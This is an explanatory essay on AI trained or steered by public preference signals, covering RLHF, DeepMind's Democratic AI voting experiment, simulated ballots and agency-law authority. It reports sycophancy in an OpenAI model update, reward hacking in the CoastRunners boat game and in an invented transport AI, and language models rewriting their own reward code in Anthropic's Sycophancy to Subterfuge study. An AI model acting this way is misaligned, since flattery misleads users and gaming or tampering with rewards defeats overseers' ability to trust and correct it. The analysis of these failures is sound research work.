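# Optimising a signal of public preference: when an AI acts on what people want, and how elicited preferences fail as values

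## What does it mean for an AI to optimise a signal of public preference?

Many AI systems are now guided by records of what people say they like, such as votes, ratings, clicks and answers to short surveys. These records are a signal of public preference, meaning data that stand in for what people want. Optimising the signal means adjusting a system until the recorded responses are as favourable as possible. Developers work this way because they can count responses but cannot write "what the public wants" as a formula. However, the recorded responses can differ from what people want in more than one way.

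In an invented example, an AI divides a town's transport budget of £6 million a year among buses, road repairs, cycle lanes and crossings. Every month it issues a plan, and one question appears on residents' phones: "Do you approve of this month's transport plan?" The share who tap "approve" is the AI's reward, the number it is trained to increase. One resident, Ruth, cares that her neighbours can get around without a car. Six links connect what Ruth cares about to a change in the bus timetable.

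| Link | In the town | What can break |
|---|---|---|
| Values to considered preference | Given the figures and an evening to think, Ruth would choose more late buses. | Two of her values may pull in opposite directions, so that no amount of thought settles on one plan. |
| Considered preference to answer | She sees the poll while queuing for coffee and taps "approve". | She answers in seconds, without the figures, and might tap the other button tomorrow. |
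| Answer to tally | Her tap joins 3,000 others. | The people who answer may not be the people who ride the bus. |
| Tally to learned model | The developers fit a model that predicts the approval share for plans nobody has voted on. | The predictions may be wrong for any plan unlike the ones in past polls. |
| Learned model to objective | The developers set the AI to make the predicted share as large as possible. | The share may leave out things the town needs, such as bridge maintenance, that no resident notices in a month. |
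| Objective to action | The AI picks a plan. | The plan may raise the share by a route nobody intended, such as spending on whatever residents see on polling day. |

A value here is a standard by which a person judges choices, including her own preferences, to be better or worse. Ruth can want a parking space outside her door and still think the street would be better without one. Her considered preference is what she would choose after getting relevant information and time to reflect. Her elicited preference is the choice she gives when asked, in the form the question allows, and the town's question allows two answers. The approval share is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what one cares about. The share (or the model's prediction of it) also becomes the AI's objective when the developers train or build the system to maximise it. Using a proxy as an objective is risky because of Goodhart's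 law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

### From comparisons to a reward model

The town needs the learned model because an AI might have to try many thousands of plans before it gets good at raising approval, and the town holds only twelve polls a year. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, faced the same shortage of human judgements when they trained AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari video games. Such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score. So the researchers had people judge less than 1% of what the systems did, fitted a model to those judgements, and used the model to score the rest.

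In the first of the procedure's three steps, a person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person marks one clip as better, the two as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. The researchers drop pairs that can't be compared. The contractors who made these comparisons averaged three to five seconds per pair.

Next, the researchers fit a function that gives each piece of behaviour a score, r. The scores have to predict the choices, according to a rule that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

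P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the rule predicts that people will pick each one half the time. If A scores one point more than B, it predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time, and if A scores three points more, about 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' points predicting who wins. Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The result is a reward model, which developers train on human judgements to predict which outputs people will approve, and then use as an objective.

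The last step is to train the system itself. The system acts, the reward model scores its behaviour, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human judgements to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task where success is easy to recognise but a reward is hard to write by hand.

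Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to the text-generating models behind chatbots. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers for a first round of training, then ranked alternative answers to prompts from a set of about 33,000. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained the language model against it on 31,000 prompts without human labels, with the reward model as the only substitute for the contractors' judgements. The method worked very well by the measure it aimed at, since contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size. The researchers described the procedure as matching the model's behaviour to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors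 and the researchers themselves. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

A reward model gives each answer one score, even when people still disagree about that answer. The usual way of fitting the model treats a split verdict as noise around an opinion that everybody shares. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if people differ because they want different things, fitting the score settles the dispute between them. This makes it a form of aggregation, the general term for any rule that turns many people's answers into one ranking, score or decision. In the town, the tally and the learned model are separate steps, so a suspicious resident could ask for the count. RLHF combines the two steps and may not produce a separate count that anyone could check.

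In most language-model training, the objective also includes a penalty for drift, which is how far the model's answers have moved from those of the model that training started with. Halpern and colleagues write the standard form as the average reward minus this penalty. Developers choose the size of the penalty. If it is small, a slight difference in score between two answers can shift most of the model's output from one to the other, so a small error in the reward model can have a large effect on behaviour.

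### Three uses of a vote

So far the town's votes have served as a reward in training. Real systems have been trained this way too, including an experimental one that learned to redistribute money in a game so as to win the players' votes. ChatGPT has feedback buttons similar to the town's. In April 2025 its maker, OpenAI, released an update to the underlying model after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The update was sycophantic. It told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and even validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Small trials before the launch had suggested that users liked it. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the fault to several changes, including the use of thumbs data, that together weakened the main reward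 signal. The episode is therefore a poor test of what votes do alone, but it does show a developer mistaking users' approval for evidence that a model was sound.

An AI can also use voting at the moment of decision, by predicting how people would vote. The system learns from past answers how people rank options, then predicts their rankings for the decision at hand and counts the predictions. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes this approach, called "virtual democracy", and its applications to autonomous vehicles, food rescue and kidney exchange. For autonomous vehicles, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) uses 18 million answers from 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The method fits a model to each voter, combines the models into one summary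 model, and applies a voting rule to the rankings that the summary model predicts for the dilemma the car faces. It is meant only for cases where every technical solution has failed and the law does not settle the matter.

For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that moves surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations that can use it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of their own priorities, such as how to weigh a long drive against a neighbourhood's poverty. For each donation, the models ranked all the possible recipients. A Borda count then combined the rankings, giving a recipient more points the higher each model placed it. The system was designed to give the resulting list to the charity's human dispatchers as a recommendation.

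Newer versions use language models to stand in for voters. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, when volunteers chose between pairs of policies drawn from 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. He tuned six language models on part of the data and had them predict the rest. Their predictions tended to be more accurate than assuming that everyone sides with their own candidate on every policy, which is good evidence that the models pick up more than party loyalty. But the predictions were tested against more of the same quick choices, so a perfect score would show that the models can predict elicited preferences, but not whether the volunteers would stand by those choices after reading the policies through.

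If the town had built a simulated ballot, its AI would predict how Ruth and the others would vote on each proposed bus route and add up the predicted votes, rather than try to maximise an approval score. One advantage is that people can see how the votes were combined more easily than if the votes had been used for training. Lee and colleagues, for example, displayed each option's Borda score and its average rank within each group of stakeholders.

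The last way to use votes is to have them produce written rules. Residents could vote on statements such as "no district should wait more than 20 minutes for a bus", and the developers could train the AI to follow the winners. Some language models already learn from a written list of principles, a "constitution". Halpern and colleagues note that such a list is itself a product of aggregation, and that applying it still requires discretion where the principles conflict. Residents can at least read a rule and object to it. But the first time money is short, the 20-minute rule may conflict with another winner, such as "never cut a school route", and residents won't have voted on which takes priority. Developers also combine written principles with user ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from the week of the withdrawal, describes starting from written principles and then using thumbs-up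 and thumbs-down ratings to teach the company's models how to apply them.

### Preference, value and permission

Suppose the town's poll stands at 80%. The council needs separate evidence for each of three conclusions it may draw from that figure: that the AI is acting on what residents want, that what they want is a good guide to what they value, and that they have authorised the AI to carry on.

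Preferentism is the view that preferences adequately represent human values and that AI should satisfy them. On a strict version, once the town has recorded Ruth's preferences correctly, there is nothing more to find out about her values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject preferentism, which they regard as the dominant assumption in the field. They hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a sum of elicited preferences may track neither what people value nor how well their lives go.

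Permission to use an AI system is a separate matter. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes the points at which the public could steer a system. The first is whether to use one for the job at all, which the paper separates from later decisions about the objective, the training and the behaviour in use. People might attach conditions to their permission, such as accepting software that filters job applications only if tests show that its bias is low enough. A system would need new authorisation before moving to a different job. This kind of permission is a mandate, meaning authority to act that is given through a procedure and limited in scope.

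Very different towns could produce the same 80%. In one, the AI provides cheap parking because residents want it. If they had seen the accident figures for the street by the school, most would have chosen a crossing there instead, and would say so. The AI followed their preference, but that preference was a bad guide to their values.

In another town, residents want late buses and would still want them after any amount of reflection. But the AI learned in training that approval rises in months when bus shelters are repainted, so it spends money on repainting them instead. The residents' preference was a good guide, but the AI did not act on it.

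In another case, residents want late buses and would still want them on reflection. The AI runs the buses for that reason, but the app presented the poll as customer research. Nobody told residents that their responses would move £6 million, and the council never voted to hand the money over. The AI therefore has no authority to spend the budget, even though the preference is real and the AI is responding to it.

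The reverse can also happen. A town might hold a proper referendum that gives the AI a year to spend the money according to monthly polls. If residents then answer the polls without thinking and the AI buys paint as a result, it still has its mandate until the year ends, much as a government elected by inattentive voters does.

412 Food Rescue handled permission cautiously. Its dispatchers made the final choice and used the simulated votes only as advice. The participants Lee and colleagues interviewed were confident that their models represented their beliefs, but no models were built for the people who eat the food. Staff at the recipient organisations answered on their behalf, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers judged that those people knew too little about how the food reached them to weigh the effects on everyone else.

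## What happened when an AI was trained to win votes?

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, trained an AI to share out money in a way that the people receiving it would vote for (*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022). They called the method "Democratic AI". Like the town with its transport budget, the experiment had a pot of money, an AI that divided it and a vote on the result. The sums were small, but the researchers could hold the same election hundreds of times with different people, which no council can do.

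### The investment game

Four people played an online game. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the game. Each player privately put some coins into a shared fund and kept the rest. The game multiplied the fund by 1.6, and a rule called the "referee" divided it among the players. The more coins players earned, the more real money they took home.

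If the referee shares the fund equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin, because all four players split the 1.6 coins it grows into. Each player therefore earns most by putting in nothing, even though the group earns most when everyone puts in all their coins.

The researchers tested the AI against three rules from political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule shares the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what that player put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they put in, so someone who gives 4 out of 4 receives as much as someone who gives 10 out of 10. The table shows how many coins each player holds at the end of a round in which players start with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and the three poorer players put in everything.

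| Rule | If the richer player puts in all 10 coins | If the richer player puts in nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Everyone holds 8.8 | Richer player 14.8, poorer players 4.8 each |
| Libertarian | Richer player 16, poorer players 6.4 each | Richer player 10, poorer players 6.4 each |
| Liberal egalitarian | Everyone holds 8.8 | Richer player 10, poorer players 6.4 each |

Under either egalitarian rule, the richer player does better by contributing less, which leaves less for the others. The libertarian rule removes that incentive, but the richer player ends up with two and a half times as much as anyone else. When 756 people played under these rules, their behaviour largely matched the table. Contributions fell over time under equal sharing and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more, while the richer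 player's contributions stayed flat.

### Training on simulated voters

People could not play enough games to train the AI, so the researchers built virtual players from the data of earlier games with roughly 4,000 people. Each virtual player was a small neural network that learned to predict how many coins a person would put in next, given what everyone had contributed and received so far.

The virtual players also had to vote. In pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was relative payout, meaning the coins the referee paid that person divided by the coins the person had started with. The researchers turned this into a formula, of the same form as the Bradley–Terry rule, for the chance that a player votes for rule A over rule B:

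P(vote for A) = 1 / (1 + e^−1.4(R_A − R_B))

Here R_A is the player's relative payout under rule A, added up over ten rounds. If rule A pays an extra 4 coins over the whole game to a player who gets 4 coins a round, the chance that this player votes for A rises from 50% to about 80%. For the richer player, the same 4 coins would raise the chance to only 64%.

So the AI's objective was itself a proxy for votes, based on a single factor. The formula had no term for fairness or how the other players fared, and it did not count any coins a player had kept out of the fund.

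In each of 10,000 training steps, the computer simulated 512 games under the AI's current rule and 512 under a rival, then adjusted the AI's rule to raise its predicted vote. That makes about 20 million simulated votes. The rival was the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other candidates in a simulated tournament. The researchers gave the AI no memory of earlier rounds, partly so they could draw its finished rule as a simple chart. They then tried the rule on new people, used the results to improve the virtual players, and trained again.

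### The elections

In the real elections, each group first played ten practice rounds with equal sharing. It then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, in random order. Players knew the referees only as "A" and "B". They then voted for the one they wanted in a final set of rounds, which paid extra money.

The rivals included the three philosophical rules, a second AI and human referees. The researchers had trained the second AI with virtual players that tried only to maximise their own earnings. The referees were 61 former players, whom the researchers trained for up to an hour and paid £2 for every vote they won.

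| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 55% |
| AI trained on self-interested players | 421 of 736 | 57% |
| Trained human referees | 138 of 219 | 63% |

The overall results barely changed between the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), and the journal version six months later. For the human referees, the figure is 63.3% in the preprint's text and 62.4% in the published text, but 63.0% when calculated from the counts.

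The AI's narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule depended on how equally the players started. When everyone began with the same number of coins, the AI's rule took 64.5% of the vote. Under the greatest inequality, Koster and colleagues report 47.4% and no reliable difference between the two rules. That figure appears to pool the two most unequal settings. The vote counts in the published chart would make it 48.8%, which is still effectively a tie.

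The virtual voters preferred the AI's rule in all 15 combinations of philosophical rival and starting coins. Real voters agreed in 14 of them, but the margins were often far off. With equal coins, for example, the virtual voters gave the AI's rule 52% against the liberal egalitarian rule, about 12 points too low. The AI's rule lost to that same rival when the poorer players started with 2 coins each, winning 46% of real votes after the virtual voters had given it 51%. The virtual voters were good enough to train a popular rule, but the researchers needed real elections to find out where they were wrong.

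Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the AI's rule paid players according to the fraction of their coins that they put in, but it paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half. It favoured poor players who gave generously over rich players who held back. Koster and colleagues found that it balanced total earnings and equality better than the rival rules did.

The AI trained on self-interested players sought votes in a simpler way, by paying the poorer majority as much as possible. When starting coins were unequal, it gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, and everyone earned less. The human referees erred in the other direction, by being too reluctant to give the richer player a low payout and by rewarding the poorer players too little for giving generously from the little they had. The referees had only three full practice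 games, compared with about five million for the AI, although they brought a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair treatment.

### What the votes tracked

After voting, players answered each of seven questions by naming one of the two referees. Three were about earnings, and covered which referee would lead to everyone, the majority, and "you individually" doing better. The other four were about which referee was fairer, better at encouraging collaboration, more lenient, and more transparent or predictable.

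Koster and colleagues found that the answers to every question except the one about leniency helped predict the vote. The answer about a player's own earnings was by far the best predictor, and the researchers concluded that voting was "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested". The link with fairness is hard to interpret because players answered after voting, so some may have called a referee fairer because they had just chosen it.

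The split between richer and poorer players also suggests self-interest. When players started with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and the rival was the libertarian rule, 92 of the 108 poorer players voted for the AI's rule, but only 4 of the 36 richer players did. The AI's rule won two-thirds of all votes, but this is weak evidence that the players as a group thought it fair, because it could simply reflect that there were three poorer players for every richer one.

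The votes were still much better evidence of which rule people would rather play under than the town's monthly poll is of which plans residents prefer. Players had experienced both options for ten rounds, whereas Ruth taps "approve" on a plan whose effects she may never have seen. Players also had money at stake in the result.

Players had no reason to vote tactically either. The chance that a rule would govern the final rounds equalled its share of the group's four votes, so each vote raised a rule's chance by 25 percentage points. Voting for the rule they liked less could only make that rule more likely. Most polls have none of these features.

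The question was narrow, which helped. People who have just spent twenty rounds earning money under two referees are well placed to say which one to keep for four more. They might answer differently if asked which rule should govern a country's taxes, or which rule they would choose before learning whether they would be rich or poor. Koster and colleagues note that people might have voted differently if someone had explained the rules to them, or if they had known which referee was human.

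### More than a majority

Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to the word "democratic" in the method's name in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*. They describe the work as experimental economics combined with machine learning. They consider it potentially important and of high quality, but argue that finding the most popular policy is only one part of democracy.

Several theories of democracy help explain what is missing when an AI is trained to win votes. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that voters choose leaders and then let them govern, so a democracy depends on leadership as well as popular policies. The political scientist Robert Dahl emphasised the parties, unions and other organisations through which people press their interests. Deliberative theorists, following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, hold that citizens should decide by exchanging reasons, and that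 they may change their minds as they do so.

This last theory raises the most direct problem for training on votes. The virtual players could change how much they contributed, but nobody could give them a reason to vote against their own payout. The real players could not argue with one another either, so a richer player could not try to persuade the others that the AI's rule was unfair, or hear their case that it was fair.

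Sætra and colleagues also worry that power may pass to the companies that hold the data and expertise if AI enters politics without enough debate. They similarly criticise WeBuildAI, the food-donation system by Lee and colleagues, warning that public participation in building algorithms is hollow unless it is connected to something like deliberation.

Koster and colleagues never proposed to let the AI govern, which is the best reply to the worry about power. They state that their results do not support "AI government", in which AI systems make policy without human intervention. They present the method as a way to develop policies that elected representatives could then adopt or reject. They also acknowledge that a method built to win votes could favour a majority over a minority, and suggest adding protections to the objective.

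Several of the same researchers later conceded much of the point about the meaning of democracy. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) cite the critique and accept that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, which overlooks deliberation, institutions and leadership. They hope that language models might help people reach agreement by talking as well as by voting.

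That concession seems right. The experiment showed that an AI can find a rule that most players prefer to several sensible alternatives, whatever one calls the method. But a council that adopted such a rule because it had won a "democratic" process would be claiming an authority that the experiment didn't test, because the players were only choosing a referee for four more rounds of a game.

In follow-up work, researchers have mostly tried to make the method less dependent on its designers. In the original experiment, the researchers chose the rival rule that the AI trained against. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later version, HCMD-zero, that started from a random rule. People played two games under it and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers used the votes to train a slightly better rule, then tried that rule with new players. After about seven cycles, the final rule was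 more popular than strong rules designed by people.

The same review warns that people who know their behaviour will train a system may try to sway it. The lottery in the original experiment made honest voting sensible for the next four rounds, but it would not prevent this problem if players also cared what rule a future AI would learn from them. As of 2025, the researchers thought the field was largely at the proof-of-concept stage and its products were not ready for real policy.

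### Voting at the moment of decision

After training, the DeepMind system needed no more votes and applied the same rule to every later group, whatever that group would have wanted. Simulated ballots instead predict people's votes on each new decision. Their task is also easier in one respect, because a simulated ballot only has to rank the options it is given. The DeepMind system had to anticipate how players would react to its rule, since their contributions determined how much money there was to share.

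Noothigattu and colleagues trained their voting system for self-driving cars on data from Moral Machine, a website of dilemmas about cars with failed brakes. Visitors typically see 13 dilemmas, each with two possible outcomes, according to *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018). The dilemmas involve twenty kinds of character, who differ in age, gender, social status, fitness and species. By 2019 the site had collected roughly forty million decisions from more than two hundred countries. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) calls this the largest public dataset on human moral judgement.

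The voting system describes each outcome as a list of features, such as the number of victims and their ages. It uses a visitor's choices to estimate how much weight that person gives to each feature. These weights give a score for any outcome, with some randomness to allow for inconsistent answers. The system then averages everyone's weights to make the summary model.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in their system, even though different rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. Their result covers rules that treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, and never penalise an option for gaining support. These include the Borda count, used in WeBuildAI, and the rule that picks the option with the most first places. Under any such rule, the option with the highest average score in the summary model wins or ties for first place.

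The car can therefore skip the election, calculate one score for each option and choose the highest. This is fast, but it means the system works much like a reward model. Its results are also harder to inspect than WeBuildAI's, because it merges the voters into one model before the dilemma arises, whereas WeBuildAI kept its participants' models separate until the votes were counted.

Averaging people's weights also gives them a reason to exaggerate. A visitor who cares a little about saving the young could pull the average further in that direction by always choosing the young. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyses the method as a contest between two groups and finds that it does not reward honest answers. It also finds that the larger group wins whenever both groups settle into stable, fixed strategies.

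Predicted votes can also mislead because how often people choose an option does not show how much better they think it is. Noothigattu and colleagues raise this problem in discussing a separate system for kidney exchange, which used 289 people's choices between patients to break ties between equally good sets of matches. They point out that even if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, saving the young patient is not necessarily worth nine times as much to society. People may choose very consistently between two options that they think are almost equally good.

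The Moral Machine answers are also weaker evidence than the DeepMind votes. Visitors judged imaginary crashes, had no stake in the result and never experienced the consequences, and their answers may depend on how the site framed the choice. The site's creators built it to learn how people make such decisions, and some of them later joined the project that used the data to automate those decisions. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) challenges that step by asking how anyone would know that a decision chosen this way was moral, a question that even a perfect prediction of the vote would not answer.

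WeBuildAI's participants had more knowledge to base their choices on than visitors to a website, because the donations were part of their work. The charity's dispatchers could also overrule the list when the models got something wrong. When a car's brakes fail, nobody has time to overrule the model, so the car carries out the model's decision even if it is wrong.

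## When does following a signal count as acting on the preference behind it?

Suppose the town's AI adds a bus at 11 p.m., and Ruth and most of her neighbours want a late bus. Whether the AI acted on their preference depends on what "acting on" means, and there are four plausible answers. It may be enough that residents got what they wanted (outcome). The AI's choice may also have to depend on what they want, so that it would have chosen differently if they had wanted something else (tracking). It may instead matter whether residents gave the AI authority to decide (authorisation). The most demanding answer is that the AI must treat their preference as a reason for adding the bus (reasons).

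A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. DeepMind's AI referee pleased most of the players who voted on it, but it would have kept applying the same rule if they had all changed their minds.

### Getting it right by luck

An outcome can match what people want by accident. Suppose the AI never looked at the poll, and a fault in the timetable software copied Friday's late bus into every other weekday. Residents would have what they want, but nobody would say that the fault acted on their preference, and the extra buses would disappear when a technician fixed it. The outcome answer still fits common sense in one respect, because people at a bus stop care about the bus and not about how an AI chose it.

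The test also fails in the other direction. The AI might add the bus because residents want it, but the drivers might then go on strike. The preference would go unsatisfied, even though the AI had acted on it as fully as any human manager could have.

Outcomes are still useful evidence. A single decision that matches what residents want may be luck, but forty matches across very different decisions would be hard to explain unless the AI's choices depended on what residents want. Even then, the matches only show how the AI chose under the conditions at the time.

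### Changing one thing at a time

Tracking is a direct test of whether the AI's action depends on the preference. Philosophers apply a similar test to knowledge. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock does not know the time, because she would have believed the same thing whatever the time was.

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin set a related condition for representatives in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she held that a representative need not literally respond to people's wishes, but that those wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant". A council officer who runs the late bus for years without thinking about residents' wishes can meet this condition, provided she would notice and respond if they changed.

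Testing an AI this way takes care, because a change in what people want usually changes their answers too. A system that follows only the answers will look as if it follows the preference. A tester can distinguish these cases by also changing the answers while keeping the preference fixed.

| What changes | What residents want now | A system that maximises approval | A system that tracks the preference |
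|---|---|---|---|
| **Preference and signal together.** After an accident outside the school, approval rises for plans with a crossing. | A crossing | Builds the crossing | Builds the crossing |
| **Signal alone.** The app starts to show a cheerful photograph beside any plan with a crossing, and approval for those plans rises. | A late bus, as before | Builds the crossing | Keeps the late bus |

A pure signal optimiser follows the signal in both cases, so only the photograph reveals it. Most checks on prediction resemble the accident. For example, Gudiño-Rosero's test on the Brazilian volunteers would have missed any quirk in how the questions steered people, because it would have shaped both the choices he used to tune the models and those he used to test them.

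No system can pass the photograph test if it only ever sees the approval share, because the two cases look identical in that figure. A human manager who saw nothing else couldn't tell them apart either. The AI needs other information, such as passenger counts or a log of changes to the app, and it has to use that information in the right way. If the developers give the log to an AI built only to maximise approval, it can learn to add photographs.

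Tracking is therefore a matter of degree. A system tracks a preference better if it can withstand more kinds of misleading change, and worse if it would miss some real changes of mind.

### The signal as target and as evidence

The difference between the two columns of behaviour comes down to what the system does with the poll. It can use the signal as a target, choosing the action with the highest expected approval:

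choose the action a that maximises E[S | a]

Or it can use the signal as evidence, choosing the action that it expects to be best for residents by their own lights, given the answers so far:

choose the action a that maximises E[U(a) | s]

S is the approval that the next poll will record, s is the answers already collected, and U(a) is the utility of action a, meaning how much it gives residents of what they want. E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability.

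An invented example shows how much a signal can differ from the preference behind it. An AI doesn't know whether residents prefer a late bus or a crossing, so it gives each a probability of one half. Its model of how people answer predicts that a trial of the late bus will raise approval 80% of the time in towns that prefer the bus, and 40% of the time in towns that prefer the crossing. The AI runs the trial, and approval rises. By Bayes' rule, the probability that residents prefer the bus is now 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or two-thirds.

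Suppose residents value their first choice at 10, the other option at 4, and fresh paint on the bus shelters at 1.

| Plan | Expected approval in the next poll | Expected utility to residents |
|---|---|---|
| Late bus | 62% | 8 |
| Crossing | 58% | 6 |
| Repainted shelters | 70% | 1 |

With approval as its target, the AI buys paint. With approval as evidence, it runs the bus.

Suppose the AI learns that the app showed a photograph during the trial, and that the photograph would have raised approval 80% of the time whatever residents wanted. The rise then carries no information about their wishes. The probability goes back to one half, and the bus and the crossing tie at 7, so it would be sensible for the AI to ask residents a better question next.

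*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) formalises the use of behaviour as evidence of what a person wants, in what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same payoff, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot starts with a range of possibilities and narrows them down by watching what the person does. When it is unsure, it gains by asking, because a true answer improves its guess and so raises the shared payoff, while a flattering but false answer does not.

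RLHF also starts by treating people's choices as evidence of what they want, but it then usually trains the AI to maximise the score from a fixed reward model fitted to those choices. The robot in an assistance game keeps revising its estimate of what people want as it acts.

The main objection is that the robot needs a correct model of how people's behaviour relates to their wishes. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that many different sets of goals can make the same behaviour look ideal, and that choosing among them may be impossible without controversial assumptions about how rational people are. If Ruth taps "approve" twelve months in a row, she may like every plan, or she may be tapping the nearest button. Another year of taps will not show which is true, but an AI that assumes she is answering carefully will become more confident that she likes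 the plans.

In the worked example, the AI's choice depended on the 80% and the 40%. If those figures were swapped, the same poll result would lead the AI to build the crossing, with the same confidence it had in the bus.

This is a serious objection, but the two uses of a signal still differ. The town can test a model of how people answer, for instance by swapping the buttons for a month, and correct the model if it is wrong. An AI that maximises approval has no estimate of what residents want, so there is nothing to correct. The objection does show that in assistance games the hard part becomes deciding how far to trust a tap, and someone still has to make that decision.

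### Trained on votes or chasing them

In an influential essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that an AI trained on approval need not be pursuing approval. On his account, the training algorithm uses reward to adjust the system, strengthening whatever tendencies led to rewarded actions, and those tendencies need not include any aim of getting reward. A standard textbook on reinforcement learning, which Gabriel quotes, instead describes maximising total reward as the agent's "sole objective".

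Two AIs that the town trained on the same polls could earn the same average approval in different ways. One forecasts how each plan would do in the next poll and picks the best. The other makes no forecasts and has learned to add buses wherever queues are long, because that raised approval during training. If the council moves polling day from the first of the month to the fifteenth, the forecaster reschedules its roadworks and painting, while the queue-watcher changes nothing. The signal shaped both systems, but only the forecaster pursues it at run time (while in use).

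We often can't tell from an AI's behaviour during training whether it is pursuing a signal or has only been shaped by it. Gabriel describes an AI trained on the score in a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Training on the score clearly produced the circling, but we can't tell from the circling whether the AI was working out how to get points or had simply acquired a habit.

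Political scientist Jane Mansbridge draws a similar contrast between two ways of getting good conduct from a representative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In her sanctions model, voters monitor representatives whose interests conflict with their own, and reward or punish them. In her selection model, voters choose someone who already has her own reasons to do what they want. For example, one councillor may run late-night buses because she fears losing her seat, and another because she has always taken the bus home herself. The votes that elected them could look the same.

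An AI that doesn't try to win votes may still fail to track preferences. The queue-watcher will keep adding buses after residents have come to want a crossing, until someone retrains it. DeepMind's referee took no votes once it was trained, so it couldn't try to win them, but it also couldn't detect that players wanted something else.

Turner argues only that training need not produce reward-seeking, and later experiments have shown that it can produce something closer to it. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks whose scoring the models could exploit. In well under 1% of trials, a model then rewrote the code that computed its own reward, which nobody had trained it to do. Knowing that a system was trained on votes therefore tells us very little about whether it seeks votes. We have to see what it does when pleasing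 voters and serving them require different actions.

### Authority without mind-reading

An official can act for the public while knowing very little about what people think. On the authorisation answer, an AI acts on a public decision if the public gave it a mandate to do so. A decision here is something people did through a procedure. If residents vote in a referendum to have the AI run a late bus, the result still stands even if a model predicts that they no longer want one.

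Authorisation can't show that the AI is behaving well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Pitkin found no standard in it for judging how a representative behaves. One can only ask whether the representative holds the position legitimately.

The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, offers a stricter version. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the rules for the United States. The principal is the person represented, and a manifestation is whatever the principal says or does to express a wish. An agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from the principal's manifestations that the principal wishes the agent to act that way.

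So the agent needs both an expression of assent from the principal and a reasonable belief about what the principal wants. In the town where the app presented its poll as customer research, residents gave no assent, so the AI has no authority however well it knows their wishes. In the town with the cheerful photographs, even if residents did agree to let the polls decide, an AI that has the app's log can't reasonably believe that they want the crossing. The legal test treats what people express as evidence of their wishes, but they must have expressed it to the agent.

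Instructions also leave gaps. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares an agent's authority to a software specification and explains that the law fills such gaps with implied authority, which covers whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to need. An AI told to run a late bus could presumably change the drivers' rota, but it could not sell the depot to pay for fuel.

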